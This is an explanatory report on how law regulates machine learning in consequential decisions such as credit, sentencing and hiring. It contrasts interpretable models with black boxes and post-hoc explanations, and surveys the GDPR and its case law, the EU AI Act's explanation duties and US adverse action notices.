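# Regulating machine learning in consequential decisions: explanation duties, interpretable-model mandates and the alternatives

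## Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations

Machine learning models are programs that learn from records of past cases to predict the outcomes of new ones. Lenders use them to estimate who will repay, employers to rank applicants, hospitals to identify patients at risk, and courts and prison services to estimate who will commit another crime. Many of these predictions are used in consequential decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as a refusal of credit, work, benefits or parole.

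Most laws on the subject impose an explanation duty, which requires the organisation to give the person reasons for the decision, whatever kind of model it used. The Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explanations of an incomprehensible model are unreliable, and that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read. Others would regulate a model's test performance, or have supervisors examine complex models. The example of a refused loan illustrates most of the terms these positions depend on.

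### One refusal, three lenders

Suppose that a person with four years of credit history, one recent missed payment and debts equal to 45% of yearly income applies to three lenders, and all three refuse. The lenders may have used very different methods. *Fair Lending Implications*, from the US bank regulator FDIC, describes credit scoring systems ranging from a form that a loan officer fills in by hand to a neural network that keeps adjusting itself.

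The first lender uses a scorecard, which MathWorks' *About Credit Scorecards* defines as a lookup table that turns a borrower's characteristics into points. The lender requires 45 points.

| Characteristic | Points available | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | Under 2 years: 5; 2 to 7 years: 15; over 7 years: 20 | 15 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | None: 30; one: 15; more: 0 | 15 |
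| Debt as a share of yearly income | Under 20%: 25; 20% to 40%: 15; over 40%: 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 35 |

The applicant can check the whole calculation. Cutting the debts to 40% of income would bring the total to 45, and two years without a missed payment would bring it to 50. A longer credit history alone would not be enough. The scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning that its builders accepted constraints, such as few rules or additive points, so that people can follow how the model produces its output.

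The second lender uses several hundred small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it, and adds up their outputs. No loan officer could follow that sum, so the lender runs a separate program afterwards. The program feeds altered versions of the application into the model, records how the score changes, and produces a feature attribution, which lists how much each input contributed to the result, such as 50% for the debts, 30% for the missed payment and 20% for everything else. The applicant learns that debt mattered most, but not how much debt would have been acceptable, or whether debt counted so heavily only because of the missed payment.

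The third lender uses the same trees but offers a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the inputs would have changed the outcome. In one of Rudin's examples, the applicant would have qualified with $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings. The applicant can act on that, and the lender can confirm it by running the model on the altered application. But a job paying $500 more a week might also have worked, and the lender has no good way of knowing which change this applicant would find easier.

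Feature attributions and counterfactuals are both post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Another common kind is a simple model that imitates the complex model's answers. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes. Fidelity isn't in question for the scorecard, because its points are the computation. As Rudin stresses, these are all explanations of a model and not of the world, so none of the three lenders has explained why people with heavy debts default.

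Each lender is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a model to make decisions. The organisation that built the model is often an outside vendor. All three lenders might satisfy an explanation duty. A US lender, for instance, must give a refused applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons, and each of the three could write one.

An interpretable-model mandate would treat them differently, because it forbids a black box for a given task when an interpretable model performs as well. The lenders with the trees would have to switch if a scorecard matched their results. Rudin also proposed a weaker rule that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The lenders could then keep their trees, but they would have to try building an interpretable model. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most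 people who use machine learning never try to.

### Complicated models and secret models

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin distinguishes two reasons for this, and both can apply to the same model. The model may be too complicated for anyone to understand, like a deep neural network or a model that combines several hundred decision trees. It may also be proprietary, in which case the owner keeps its workings secret, however simple they are.

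The distinction matters for regulation because secrecy and complexity require different remedies. If the owner of a complicated model publishes it, outsiders know which inputs it uses and can probe its parts, but they still can't follow it as a whole. Outsiders may be unable even to submit test cases to a simple model that is kept secret, but they could follow it as soon as it was published.

The standard example of secrecy is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a set of scores from Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. US courts and corrections agencies use it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. Northpointe describes it as decision support for placing offenders in the community, covering the risks they pose and their needs. Its best-known outputs are two recidivism (reoffending) scores from 1 to 10, one for crime in general and one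 for violent crime.

Critics often describe COMPAS as a model with over 130 inputs, and Rudin did so in 2018. For the risk scores that is too many. The questionnaire has 137 items, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a critical article of January 2018, states that most of them concern needs and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, worked through the company's documentation and set out the formula that it gives for the violence score:

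violence score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three terms are subscales built from 9, 12 and 5 questionnaire items, 26 in total. Some of the disagreement over the number of inputs probably comes from counting a subscale as one input or as several. The weights (the w's) are secret, but anyone who had them and the scoring of the subscales could work out a result on paper. Rudin concluded from the documentation that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if it were not proprietary.

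Even the published formula proved unreliable. The formula implies that scores fall with age in a straight line, but Rudin and colleagues found that they did not in records from Broward County, Florida. Northpointe answered that the formula was an informal description for practitioners. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that the company also described the model as logistic regression, a long-established statistical technique, on a small set of transformed inputs. Northpointe added that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring logic. That may well be true, but it doesn't help the person being scored. By March 2020, according to Rudin and colleagues, the company was trying to make its model public under a patent.

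Rudin points out that a vendor relying on secrecy also has a reason to make its product more complicated than the task needs, because a rival could easily reverse-engineer a short formula.

### A recidivism model in four lines

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents an interpretable model for the same task, built from the Broward County data with the paper's algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). The model predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. "Priors" are prior offences.

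```
IF       age 18–20 and male          →  arrest
ELSE IF  age 21–23 and 2–3 priors    →  arrest
ELSE IF  more than 3 priors          →  arrest
ELSE                                 →  no arrest
```

The reader goes down the list and stops at the first line that fits. A 22-year-old with three priors meets the second rule, so the prediction is arrest. A 40-year-old with two priors meets none of the earlier rules, so the last line applies. Angelino and colleagues found the list about as accurate as COMPAS on these data.

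It looks like a rule of thumb that a probation officer might have made up, but a program chose it. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the list gains a rule only when that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long. For each unfinished list, the algorithm therefore calculates the lowest value that any completion of it could reach, and it discards the unfinished list if a complete one has already done better. The result comes with a proof that no other list of its kind, assembled from the same stock of candidate conditions, has a lower value on the training data.

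Northpointe objected that a search procedure like this is neither simple nor interpretable. Rudin and colleagues replied that only the complexity of the finished model matters, since that model makes the predictions. That seems right for someone contesting a score, but a regulator who wants to know why the list has these rules and not others would still have to understand something about the search.

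Being able to read a model is no reason to approve of it. This one predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. It predicts no arrest for a 19-year-old woman with three priors, but predicts arrest for her at 21 with the same record. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using the model. They argue that people can criticise it because they can see what it computes. Angelino and colleagues also warn against basing policy on such lists, which do not show what causes crime or account for how harmful different mistakes are.

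### Interpretability is a matter of degree

Few models are as short as that one. Rudin describes a spectrum from models in which a person can see how all the inputs act together to models under a single light constraint, such as a credit score that may never fall when income rises and everything else stays the same.

What counts as readable also depends on the field. For structured records such as credit files, having few terms is often a useful measure of a model's readability, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. That measure doesn't suit photographs, because people don't interpret images pixel by pixel. For images, Rudin favours networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of stored examples. Such a network labels a bird a "clay-colored sparrow" because the bird's head and throat resemble those of known sparrows.

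Even a long model can have a short explanation for each person's decision. Rudin gives the example of a lender with hundreds of refusal rules, one of which might combine a recent delinquency with a high share of delinquent accounts. Writing out the whole model could take pages, but a refused applicant who meets that rule needs to see only that rule, because it is sufficient for refusal whatever else is in the file. Whether such a model counts as interpretable depends on whether the test applies to the whole model or to one decision.

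Many papers use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, which hides these differences. Angelino and colleagues wrote that the "right to an explanation" in EU rules would legally require interpretable predictions. Rudin, one of those colleagues, wrote in 2018 that the same rules require only an explanation, not an interpretable model, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate or complete. Statutes also use the terms loosely. The EU's AI Act requires that deployers of high-risk systems be able to "interpret" the output, but it does not require an interpretable model.

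### What critics fear from black boxes

The critics cite six risks: false reasons, undetected errors, hidden discrimination, decisions that nobody can contest, scores that people cannot combine with outside facts, and vendors who face no consequences for mistakes. Some come from complexity and others from secrecy.

A post-hoc explanation can give a false reason by naming something the model never used. Rudin imagines a recidivism model that uses age and criminal record but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the US data, so a second model built to explain the first could imitate its predictions quite well with the rule that a person will face arrest "because they are black". The defendant would receive an offensive and false explanation of the model's prediction.

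Undetected errors can begin with a typing mistake. Rudin calculated that if staff get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all 130-item questionnaires will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73%, and about 23% for the 26 items behind the violence score. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the COMPAS study, mentions a Mr Rodríguez who lost a bid for parole because of such an error.

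Faults in the model itself can be harder to trace. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air quality ratings from a proprietary model by the company BreezoMeter. The model rated the air as good while other models rated it dangerous and people found ash on their cars, and Rudin expects that outsiders will never learn why. Mistakes also happen with readable models, and Rudin and colleagues claim only that errors are easier to find in a simple one. They cite a miscalculated score from a transparent system that contributed to the release of a man who then committed a murder while on bail.

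In the best-known charge of hidden discrimination, *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) at the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In part of the supporting analysis, they concluded that race raised a defendant's score even after controlling for age, sex and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues answered that this result rested on a wrong assumption about how the secret formula treats age, and that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. But they could not rule out discrimination either. The questionnaire includes a question about how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage, which looks like a proxy for social class, and nobody outside the company can see how much such answers count. Neither the accusation nor the defence is conclusive, because the formula is secret.

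A person who cannot see how a score was calculated also has little basis for contesting it. According to Rudin and colleagues, the presentence report that a judge receives in Wisconsin includes a notice that COMPAS is proprietary but no explanation of how the defendant's score was calculated. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) adds that secret scores come without independent guarantees of fairness or performance.

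Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that Michigan's corrections department set December 1, 2026 as the date to start testing a new prisoner classification system, developed with the nonprofit Recidiviz. A prisoner's classification affects freedom of movement, supervision and access to some programmes. The department expects the system to make predictions of future violence about 30% more accurate. Its announcement did not explain how it calculated that figure, so the announcement gives prisoners no basis for disputing it.

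Even a correct score is hard to combine with facts that the model leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, if they know about the omission. A judge who wants to give credit for a drug treatment programme can't tell how large the adjustment should be without knowing how much age or past offences added to the score. Rudin and colleagues conclude that the judge is likely either to ignore the score or to defer to it, although the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS at sentencing on the understanding that it was only advisory. By contrast, if a loan officer using the scorecard learns that the missed payment was the bank's own mistake, the applicant gets 15 points back and passes with 50.

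The last risk concerns incentives. Rudin observes that a prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake in a score, while the company that designed the score loses nothing. She compares such vendors to the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that Northpointe put years of research into COMPAS, and that companies may not do such work if anyone can copy the result. They reply that academics have always been willing to build recidivism models for free. That is plausible for criminal justice, where a usable model can be four lines long, but less obviously so in fields where the data are private and the model needs constant upkeep.

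## Requiring reasons for decisions: European law

European lawmakers have responded to these risks mainly with explanation duties. At least four EU laws contain a right to reasons for some consequential decisions, and none of them bans black-box models. The laws differ in who must give the reasons, how much automation triggers the duty, and whether the reasons must match what the model did.

### The case for a right to reasons

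BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, makes a full case for these duties in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). BEUC argues that a company knows how it scored an applicant, while the applicant knows only the outcome. Without reasons, people cannot tell whether a decision was justified, contained a mistake or discriminated against them, so they cannot use the rights that other laws already give them. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors."

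On this view, people need reasons mostly so that they can act on them, for example by complaining, suing, supplying a missing fact or deciding to drop the matter. BEUC cites *Ligue des droits humains*, a ruling on police data in which the EU's Court of Justice held that people need enough information to judge whether going to court is worthwhile. The court applied the same reasoning to credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A right to contest an automated decision does not fully protect people who cannot understand why it went against them.

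BEUC also expects companies to be less inclined to use discriminatory criteria if they may have to disclose them. Unlike rules about technology, a duty to give reasons applies to the decision, so lawmakers don't have to revise it whenever lenders move from scorecards to decision trees or neural networks.

The reasons for one refusal would rarely show that a system used biased data or that nobody had validated it properly, because such faults usually become visible only across many cases. BEUC therefore seems too hopeful in suggesting that an explanation could reveal them. It also offers no evidence on how often people who receive explanations find errors in them.

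The main duties are as follows.

| Law | Who must explain | What triggers the duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation that controls the data | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | May 25, 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider, to the deployer | Supplying a high-risk system | December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, to the affected person | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III | August 2, 2026 on paper |
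| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | A credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | November 20, 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The platform | A decision that an automated system takes or supports | National laws due by December 2, 2026 |

### The GDPR and the dispute over its meaning

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions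 must contain its own safeguards.

Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, lists a right to an explanation of the decision among the suitable safeguards, but Article 22 itself does not mention explanations. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about the decision's significance and expected consequences.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether these provisions create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that they do not. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding, and legislators had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it out. The phrase "the logic involved" also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which require organisations to inform people about the use of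 their data, usually before any decision is made. At that stage an organisation can describe only how its system works in general. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the same words in Article 15 entitle people only to the same general description, and they called this a right to be informed.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that the information has to be meaningful to the person asking for it, who usually has no technical training. They argued that it must at least enable that person to use their rights under the GDPR and human rights law. They also doubted that one can separate a description of a system from an explanation of its decisions, since someone who knows how a system works and what data went in can often work out the result. That is true of the scorecard in the three-lender example, where the general table of points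 is enough to calculate the applicant's 35, but much less true of several hundred decision trees.

The dispute was therefore about whether "the logic involved" means the logic of the system or of the particular decision. In 2025 the Court of Justice decided that it means both, and that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The judges used recital 71 to interpret the article. They also reasoned from the right's purpose, much as Selbst and Powles had done, which is to give people the explanation they need to contest the decision. But people have to ask for the explanation, and the judgment covers only decisions that count as fully automated under Article 22.

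### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

That limit could have excluded most credit scoring, because a credit bureau typically calculates the score and a bank then decides on the loan. In one case, a bank refused a loan to a person with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau, and the person asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

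The Court of Justice rejected that argument on December 7, 2023. According to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the outcome depends decisively on it. This applies, for example, when a lender grants or refuses a contract largely because of the score.

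If only the lender's action counted as a decision, the credit bureau would owe no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score. To close this gap, the judges in SCHUFA placed the duty on the bureau, which has the information. The ruling does not cover a lender who treats the score as one consideration among several, and the Court did not define how heavily a lender must rely on the score for the ruling to apply.

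### Dun & Bradstreet: what an explanation must contain

SCHUFA settled who has to explain but not what the explanation must contain. The second question arose in a dispute in Vienna over a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, whom the Court of Justice calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by the company now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

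CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order, claiming a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court ruled against the company. D&B had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that nobody could understand a score from that. The ruling became final. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused, saying that D&B had already met its duty, although the company had supplied nothing further.

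CK then went to another court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to determine what D&B owed her. The expert's minimum list contained:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. For a points-based model, this would amount to handing over the scorecard with some worked examples. The Vienna court had reason to want a check, because the information D&B had sent CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, which could hardly explain why the operator had refused her.

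The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people would understand neither. A company cannot refuse to explain because its model is too complicated, but it does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. The Court therefore did not adopt the expert's list or accept D&B's position.

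The judges also said that in a case like CK's it may be enough, for example, to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judges did not call it that. The third lender in the earlier example gave this kind of reason, using a model that no one could read.

All three lenders could therefore try to comply without changing their models. The lender with the scorecard has the easiest task, because a table of three characteristics is hardly a complex formula. The lender with the counterfactual can rely on the Court's own example. The lender who reports only that debts counted for 50% of the result is in a weaker position, because that figure does not show what change would have altered the outcome. Still, the judgment gives companies some reason to avoid black boxes, because a company that cannot explain its model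 accurately and intelligibly cannot meet the duty. Some other European and French rulings restrict opaque models more directly.

The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful to the model. An explanation that named an input the model never used would breach Article 15, however plausible it sounded. But the Court did not state how closely an explanation must match the model or how to measure the match.

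The judgment also gave the person little means of checking the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be extensive enough for CK to verify it. The judges answered that she can check her own personal data through the ordinary right of access, and that D&B would have to explain any discrepancy between the score it reported to her and the one that led to the refusal. They did not require the company to give her the formula or the list of comparable scores. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the good score D&B reported to her contradicted the refusal. If D&B had sent a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she would probably have had no reason to question it.

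The case also shows the risk of delay. The judgment of February 27, 2025 came more than five years after the final Austrian ruling, and the court in Vienna then still had to apply it.

### Trade secrets go to a court or an authority

Under Austrian law, people had, as a rule, no right of access if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case.

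A company that claims secrecy must now hand the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the person's interest against the company's and decides whether the person receives all of the information, part of it or a substitute. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of comparable scores might. Secrecy can limit what the person sees, but according to the GDPR's preamble, it should not be a reason to withhold everything.

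Such a procedure deals with part of the problem of proprietary models, because the makers of a secret score could not simply assert that everything about it is confidential. But the person may still have to trust a court's or regulator's conclusion about a document the person has not seen, and the court will often need an expert to understand it, as the Vienna court did.

### The AI Act: Articles 13 and 14

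The AI Act of 2024 takes a product-safety approach, imposing requirements on "high-risk" systems before they reach the market. Its Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits, university admission and parts of law enforcement.

Article 13 of the Act, as adopted, requires a provider (the organisation that develops a system or has it developed) to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A bank could demand these instructions from its vendor, but Article 13 gives a refused applicant no such claim.

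Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to build systems that people can supervise. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends), interpret the output correctly, and override it. The article refers to the available tools and methods for interpreting the output.

Neither article requires an interpretable model. The reference to tools would make little sense if one were required, because an interpretable model such as a scorecard needs no tools to interpret it. The articles also don't explicitly require explanations to be faithful to the model. A provider that supplied a feature attribution program of unknown reliability would have a weak case that it had met a duty to enable correct interpretation, but the text sets no test that the program would have to pass.

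### Article 86: reasons from the deployer

Article 86 is the part of the Act that resembles the GDPR right. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the official online text, a person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

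The European Parliament added this right in June 2023. Neither the European Commission's draft nor the member states' position contained it. Wendehorst and Dorffner trace the right at least indirectly to wording in an earlier opinion that Wendehorst wrote for the same Austrian ministry. They call it the Act's only individual right in the strict sense.

Article 86 mainly adds coverage of decisions in which a person takes part. Suppose a system ranks 200 job applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20 files before choosing five. The recruiter exercises judgement over those 20, so a company could argue that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. Under Article 86, an applicant ranked 150th could still ask what part the ranking played. It is unclear how strongly the system must influence the decision. The Act's preamble refers to decisions based predominantly on the system's output, while Wendehorst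 and Dorffner would include any use that by its nature could substantially influence the result. They concede that SCHUFA had already removed much of the need for a separate right.

The right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, although Annex III lists them, and EU or national law may create further exceptions. Annex III leaves out systems that detect financial fraud. The Act also lets providers classify some Annex III systems as not high-risk when those systems don't materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that Article 86 then does not apply. But they argue that a deployer of a high-risk system cannot escape the duty to explain by claiming to have used the system only in a minor way, because deployers could then avoid explaining whenever they liked.

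Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. An applicant refused a loan by a fully automated decision would therefore rely on the GDPR. BEUC regards the overlapping rights as complementary. It wants official guidelines to require deployers to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons when they refuse a request for an explanation.

The article contains no detailed instructions on what information a company must provide, as Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) note in *Enlightenment 4.0*, another report for the Austrian ministry. The article does not expressly require the explanation to be accurate, and it does not restrict the type of model. BEUC argues that the reasoning in Dun & Bradstreet should apply here too, since both laws use the idea of meaningful information and aim to let people exercise their rights. If courts agree, a deployer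 would have to describe what the system actually did. That would be harder for a bank that bought its model from a vendor than it was for D&B, which ran its own scoring, and the bank would depend on what the vendor had supplied under Article 13.

BEUC envisages a second step, in which a person who finds signs of a violation complains to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. Wendehorst and Dorffner are more sceptical and think it unclear how far that complaint counts as a remedy.

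### Does Article 86 already apply?

The Act's general start date was August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14, to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III. It cites late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities.

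Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the general application date stayed the same except for provisions with their own dates. On a plain reading, then, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. Some summaries give the impression that it applies later. For example, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) says the obligations of providers and deployers of Annex III systems apply from December 2, 2027, without mentioning Article 86.

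The right is also hard to use for now because Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, do not apply until December 2027. A claimant could respond that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, so the uses it covers are already clear.

The amended Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. For high-risk systems on the market or in service before the Chapter III rules begin, the Act, apart from its prohibitions, applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. Operators include deployers. Every system that a lender or employer uses today was on the market before December 2, 2027, so on this wording its deployer does not yet owe anyone an Article 86 explanation, and may never owe one if the design stays the same. A claimant could object that the preamble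 discusses this grace period mostly in terms of certification and other product requirements, which have little to do with an individual's right to reasons, but the article makes no such distinction.

Article 86 is thus formally in force, but a person who relied on it in December 2026 would probably lose. After 2027, much will depend on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change, since credit and recruitment models need regular updating. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

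Article 86 is already being litigated. *Yettel Bulgaria* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) records that in November 2024 a Sofia court asked the Court of Justice about the article in a case between a telecoms company and a consumer. *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (Covington, 2025) summarises the questions, which include whether a court can order a trader to produce source code and whether a judge must carry out the human review. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identifies a second pending case that asks about the article. In May 2026 Smith thought neither case could succeed on the basis of Article 86, at least not yet.

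### Credit and platform work

Two directives contain more specific rights. Unlike the GDPR and the AI Act, directives take effect mainly through national legislation, so people's rights depend on what each country has enacted.

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Member states had to adopt their laws by November 20, 2025 and apply them from November 20, 2026. When a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand human intervention, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask the lender to review the result. If a lender refuses an application after a check that relied on automated processing, it has to tell the applicant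 this and say that a human assessment is available.

"Involves" is a much lower threshold than the GDPR's "solely". An applicant whose file went from a scoring program to a loan officer has a right to an explanation without having to prove that the score was decisive. The directive restricts some of the information that lenders may use, including data from social networks, but lets them choose the type of model and contains no explicit fidelity test. If a refusal counts as fully automated, the applicant could also use the GDPR to demand an explanation of the principles actually applied.

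The Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and the platform must provide a contact person to discuss the decision with. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can request a review, and the platform then has two weeks to send a precise and adequately substantiated reply.

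The directive also requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their decision systems and the relative importance of each. A platform with a simple points formula could meet this requirement by publishing the weights. A platform with a neural network would have to estimate each parameter's importance, and the directive does not specify how accurate the estimate must be. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate an account, though that person may still consult a black-box model.

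### A proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The current article is worded as a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, with exceptions. The proposed version would state when organisations may make such decisions. The grounds would remain contract, law and consent, but an organisation could rely on the contract ground even if a human could have made the decision. That would make it easier to automate loan refusals, for instance. The proposal would still require safeguards and would not limit the type of model.

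According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated the AI Act amendments from the rest of the package and passed them first, and the GDPR changes were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

Meanwhile, regulators are enforcing Article 22 as it stands. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under the article. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has chosen automated recruitment for its 2027 joint enforcement action. Employers who say a person makes the final choice may then have to show how often that person disagrees with the software.

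## Requiring reasons for decisions: United States law

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR's right to an explanation. Its main explanation duty covers only credit, but is about forty years older than the GDPR and applies whether a loan officer or a machine learning model refused the applicant. It is also more explicit about accuracy than the European laws. In 2022 a federal regulator published a document concluding from this accuracy requirement that lenders may not use some black-box models at all. The regulator has since withdrawn the document, but not the rule it was based on. States have begun to write broader but weaker laws that cover jobs, housing and other decisions.

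### The adverse action notice

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, age and other grounds, and required lenders to tell refused applicants why. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the Senate's reasons. Senators expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. They also wanted the explanations to be useful to applicants, who might learn that they had lived in the area too briefly, had changed jobs too recently or already had too much debt. Fifty years later, BEUC makes much the same case for explanation duties in Europe.

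The act is implemented by Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over from the Federal Reserve in 2011. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The duty to give reasons also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. The lender can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Either way, they must be specific and must be the principal reasons. It isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score.

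The official commentary on the notice rule, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender uses a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason for the decision. For example, it must name the age of the applicant's car if that is what lowered the score, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If an application goes through both scoring and an officer's review, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed, or from both if the score was borderline and the officer then refused the application.

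This is close to an express fidelity requirement, and US lenders have been subject to it for decades. The Court of Justice had to read a similar requirement into the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, through the words "actually applied".

The notice can also contain very little detail. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. In the earlier example of three lenders, the applicant might learn only that the reasons were "debt as a share of income" and "missed payments". None of the lenders would have to mention that debts of 40% of income would have been acceptable, although the one with the scorecard could read that off its table.

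A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. Because those factors explain the score and not the lender's decision, the CFPB doesn't accept them as a substitute for the reasons ECOA requires.

### Which reasons are the principal ones?

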